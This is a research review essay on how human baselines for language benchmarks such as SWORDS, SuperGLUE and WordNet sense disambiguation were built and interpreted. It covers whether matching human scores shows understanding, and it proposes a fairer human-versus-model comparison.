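Whether people outscore models depends on which people are tested. The second panel beat every model in 2021, but people answering from memory only tied with GPT-3 on F_a. The same problem comes up in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), which tested 73 people and more than 40 model set-ups on whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. The best model, Kimi K3, got 94.5% right. The better half of the people averaged 78.5%, a majority vote of the people got 86.2%, and the best single person got 95.7%. So the model is far ahead of people or slightly behind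 them, depending on which human score is used. The best person's score is the least reliable of these figures, because each person judged only 48 comments and the top scorer out of 73 probably had some luck.

The claim that the score measures an ability is harder to defend. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, which is what they are able to do. A student can do well by cheating, or know the material and do badly because of panic. They argue that researchers who study people use the distinction to question both good and bad results, while those who study language models use it almost only to discount good ones.

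A bad result on SWORDS clearly hid an ability in BERT, which ranked the candidates better once Wada and colleagues used more of its layers, without changing the model itself. GPT-3's repetitions may also have hidden an ability. Lee and colleagues ran it at temperature 0, where the model always writes the most probable next token, and this tends to make language models repeat themselves. Its short lists therefore don't show that it could not produce other words.

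Lexical substitution is surely related to understanding, but a person can understand a sentence and still be bad at replacing its words. Someone who learned English as an adult may understand "It's very reassuring" perfectly but know no other word for "very", and would score badly on SWORDS because of a small vocabulary.

The 2021 results do support two narrower conclusions. First, the BERT vectors that Lee and colleagues used separated good substitutes from bad ones less well than the votes of ten people did. Lee and colleagues argue that a model should give similar vectors to words that can replace each other in a sentence, and they take the gap only as evidence that such models have room to improve. Second, learning to predict words did not by itself make BERT good at replacing them when researchers used simple methods. Both conclusions are about a model together with a way of using it,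 and neither needs the word "understanding".

### How the gap on SuperGLUE closed

Models had already closed a large gap with people on one language test. People scored 87.1 on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks from 2018, and a model reached 88.4 by July 2019. In response, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced eight harder tasks. Its best baseline, BERT with extra training on related data, averaged 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people.

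Part of that gap came from how they chose the tasks. They tried each proposed task on people and on a BERT baseline, then dropped those that were too hard for people without much training or too easy for BERT. A task therefore had to show a gap to be included. They still expected the gap to be challenging to close.

The gap closed in under two years. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that a single model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and that a combination of several such models reached 90.3 a week later. The table gives each task's score, averaging the two measures where a task has two, as the benchmark does.

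| Task | BERT with extra training, 2019 | People | DeBERTa, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 79.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB (is the writer committed to a claim?) | 87.6 | 97.4 | 96.1 |
| COPA (pick the likelier cause or effect) | 73.8 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| MultiRC (mark each answer right or wrong) | 47.1 | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD (fill in a name from a news story) | 71.7 | 91.5 | 94.3 |
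| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 79.0 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC (same sense of a word in two texts?) | 69.5 | 80.0 | 76.4 |
| WSC (who does a pronoun refer to?) | 64.3 | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Average | 71.5 | 89.8 | 89.9 |

DeBERTa beat people on only three of the eight tasks. Its overall lead depended on MultiRC, where it scored nine points higher than people. Without that task, people would have led by 93.1 to 91.9. DeBERTa scored lower than people on WiC, the task closest to lexical substitution.

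In practice, researchers treated the disappearance of a gap as a sign that they needed a harder test, not as proof that a model understood English. DeBERTa's developers claimed only a higher average score than people's, and the AI Index (2021), Stanford's annual survey of the field, concluded that progress had begun to outpace the tests. Wang and colleagues had reacted the same way when models passed people on GLUE. They called it no longer suitable for measuring progress, and noted that models still scored 0.42 against people's 0.80 on its diagnostic set.

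### How the human scores came about

Two years later, in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human scores themselves. By then people had dropped to eighth place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, and the best systems beat them on six of its ten tasks, which include two diagnostic sets.

On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only 3% to 40% of the items the models answered. On BoolQ, they answered 100 of the 3,245 questions. For most tasks, the human score came from a majority vote among several people, but for WiC it was the average of individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%. A majority vote would probably have raised the human score on WiC and put DeBERTa further behind.

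Participants' pay ranged from $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD to $23.75, and was unknown for some tasks. One of these was MultiRC, where people got 18.2% of simple right-or-wrong decisions wrong. Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay explains some of this, but the answer key probably contributed too. For one MultiRC question, it marks "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong. A model trained on thousands of examples can learn the patterns in such a key, while a person who reads carefully loses points for correct answers.

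They also gave six WiC items to 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen. On three of the six, most people disagreed with the answer key. For example, the key treats "fall" as having the same sense in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", but 17 of the 24 people who answered disagreed. Six items are too few to show how common such errors are.

Some systems had also succeeded without doing the task. On tests that ask whether one sentence follows from another, models did surprisingly well when they saw only the second sentence, because the people who wrote the false second sentences often used words such as "not". Similarly, GPT-3.5 did nearly as well at simplification when it wasn't given the sentence.

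Declerck and colleagues conclude that nobody had real evidence of superhuman language ability in models. They say they can't rule it out either, because no one had compared people and models under the right conditions. Both points apply to SWORDS, although its flaws mostly helped people, whereas SuperGLUE's mostly put them at a disadvantage.

### From an equal score to understanding

The converse argument is that a model that scores as well as people must understand as they do. It assumes that scoring that well requires understanding, which is usually a safe assumption about people. An exam can ask only a few dozen questions, but people tend to misunderstand a subject in familiar ways, and a good examiner picks questions that expose those misunderstandings.

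Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that an exam designed for people is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. Otherwise the model can answer the exam questions correctly while its other answers fit no interpretation of the concept that a person would hold. They found such cases across all the models, tasks and domains they tested, along with signs that individual models held inconsistent ideas of the same concept.

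A similar check would be easy to add to lexical substitution. A person who offers "business" for "service" in "launched a diaper service" will agree a minute later that the two words are interchangeable there. Researchers could ask a model for substitutes, then ask it in a separate session whether each one keeps the meaning. If the model often rejected its own substitutes, a high score would be weaker evidence that it understood the sentence. The published SWORDS comparisons don't include this check.

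Parity is still worth something as evidence if a gap is. Let U stand for "the model understands sentences of this kind". How strongly each result counts depends on a ratio:

strength of a gap as evidence against U = P(gap | not U) / P(gap | U)

strength of parity as evidence for U = P(parity | U) / P(parity | not U)

A model either falls short of people or it doesn't, so P(parity | U) = 1 − P(gap | U), where U means that the model understands, and the same holds for not-U. If parity were equally likely with and without understanding, the same would be true of a gap, and neither result would be evidence about understanding.

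A gap and parity can differ in strength as evidence, though. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model that understands would fall short 10% of the time and one that doesn't would fall short 60% of the time. A gap is then evidence against understanding by six to one, and parity is evidence for it by 90 to 40, or 2.25 to one. The 10% is surely too low for SWORDS in 2021, where the panel had advantages that no model shared. If a model that understood would have fallen short half the time, the gap is evidence against understanding by only 1.2 to one.

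### Can any test of behaviour show understanding?

All this assumes that behaviour is evidence of understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on that question. The best-known argument against is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. The answers look fluent to people outside, but the person understands none of them. Stevan Harnad turned this into the symbol-grounding problem in 1990, with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more symbols, and for the symbols to have meaning, some must connect to things outside language.

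The linguist Emily Bender applies the same idea to language models. In her example, described in the Spanish-language survey *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), a person who doesn't know Thai is locked in a library of Thai books. With unlimited time, the person might learn to produce plausible replies from the patterns in the books, but would never understand the language. *Large Language Models Understanding* (Nissani, 2025) similarly argues that an "inherent ambiguity barrier" prevents such models from linking words to definite concepts.

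Lexical substitution can hardly settle this dispute. A person with Harnad's dictionary and enough Chinese text could learn which words can replace which others, and in which sentences, without learning what any of them refer to. On Harnad's view, that person could match the SWORDS panel and understand nothing. A gap would also be irrelevant, because the argument rests on how the model learned. Interpreting a low score as a lack of understanding therefore assumes that behaviour is evidence of understanding.

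Others accept it, with conditions. Zimmerman and colleagues, who tested models on invented languages, believe that a well-designed task can show that a model uses meaning. But they are wary of ordinary benchmarks, because many don't establish that success requires the ability being tested. For example, they cite work in which models' scores on school mathematics problems fell after small controlled changes to the problems.

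The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) extends the point to tests of grammar, where researchers may expect near-perfect accuracy from a model but excuse people's mistakes as slips. SWORDS avoids this mistake because its human score is what people achieved, errors included. But a reader who sees only "people substantially outperform models" may imagine people doing far better than they did.

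If "understanding" means using meaning reliably, including where shortcuts fail, a substitution test that includes such cases can provide evidence of it. If understanding requires a connection to the world outside text, no substitution test can detect it.

### What the old gaps imply for the models of late 2026

We can infer almost nothing about current models from the gaps found between 2019 and 2023. Since GPT-3.5, models have become far better at choosing the right sense of the target word, which is the part of the task that depends most on the sentence.

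Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, tested how well 57 models could choose the WordNet sense of a word in a passage. The leading models scored around 95%, with GPT-5.5 highest at 95.6%, though newer models have come out since. A year earlier, Meconi and colleagues had found that GPT-4o scored 82.5% on 400 items, compared with 91.25% for a human expert. Some of the improvement comes from a difference in answer keys. When three lexicographers corrected the key, GPT-5.5 gained 190 of the 4,861 items and lost five, a net gain of 3.8 percentage points.

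The models don't get their high scores by guessing the most common sense. Philippov and colleagues normally listed the senses from most to least frequent, so always choosing the first would score 61.6%. When they shuffled the lists, that strategy's score dropped to 25.2%, but the five models they retested lost only 0.23 points on average.

How models compare with people depends on how finely the dictionary divides senses. With broad senses, a top model agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. With WordNet's fine-grained senses it did worse, though the experts often disagreed too.

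These results make it very likely that a current model would beat GPT-3.5 on SWORDS, but they don't prove that current models match people at substitution, because choosing a sense from a list is easier than finding "frank" and rejecting "guileless". A score equal to the panel's would be hard to interpret. The model might have seen the published answers, and a model with better judgement than either group of judges would still lose points wherever it disagreed with the first group.

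### A fair comparison

A new comparison should start with sentences that no model has seen, half of them using the target word in a less common sense. People and models would then do exactly the same task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, recommends giving both sides the same instructions, examples, response format and access to tools. For substitution, this means that both write their own lists from the passage alone and decide when to stop. That would remove the ready-made candidates and the penalty for always listing ten words.

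Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education and reporting what percentage of them the model outperforms. This would replace the single "human" score with a range of individual scores. Researchers who also want a pooled score should merge ten people's lists and compare the result with ten merged answers from the model.

The experiment's report should describe the people as carefully as the models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, requires the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. These details can change the result. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed people and 20 models the same pictures and questions. Thirteen models beat people who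 saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 101 earlier benchmark reports they checked, about half had no human score, and only one gave a time limit.

Next, the researchers would pool every word that any person or model had offered, remove duplicates, shuffle them and give them to new judges who don't know where each word came from. *KnowMe-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand a person's life, similarly had a single language model grade human and model answers under the same rules without knowing which was which. For substitution, people should do the judging, at least until someone has checked a model's verdicts against theirs. The judges should say whether they would write each word and, separately, whether it keeps the meaning, because a word can meet one condition but not the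 other. Any model added later would need its new words judged too, or its score would suffer as ChatGPT's did in the Chinese data.

This would be affordable. With 300 target words, 40 pooled candidates for each and ten judges, it would take 120,000 judgements, about a third of what SWORDS collected. At the SWORDS rate of ten cents for ten candidates, that costs $1,200, which leaves room to pay the judges properly. If we guess that the difference between a model and a person typically varies by 25 points from one target to the next, 300 targets would give a margin of error of about three points, compared with five for the 89 targets of the SWORDS panel.

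The last part is a control in which some people and a separate run of each model would see only the target word and its part of speech, not the sentence. The same judges would rate their substitutes against the full passage. If losing the sentence lowered people's scores a lot but barely lowered those of a model that scored well, the model would be getting most of its points from vocabulary and good guesses about the word's usual sense.

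The people who saw only the word would also let researchers compare mistakes, as the argument of Mancoridis and colleagues requires. Kang and colleagues did this with pictures. If a model gets a share p of N items right, people get a share q, and their errors are unrelated, they should disagree on about N[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] items. By this formula, one model, SigLIP, should have disagreed with the people who had only a glimpse on about 430 items. It disagreed on about 370, so it tended to fail where they failed. With substitution, researchers could see whether a model's mistakes look more like those of people who read the sentence or those of people who never saw it.
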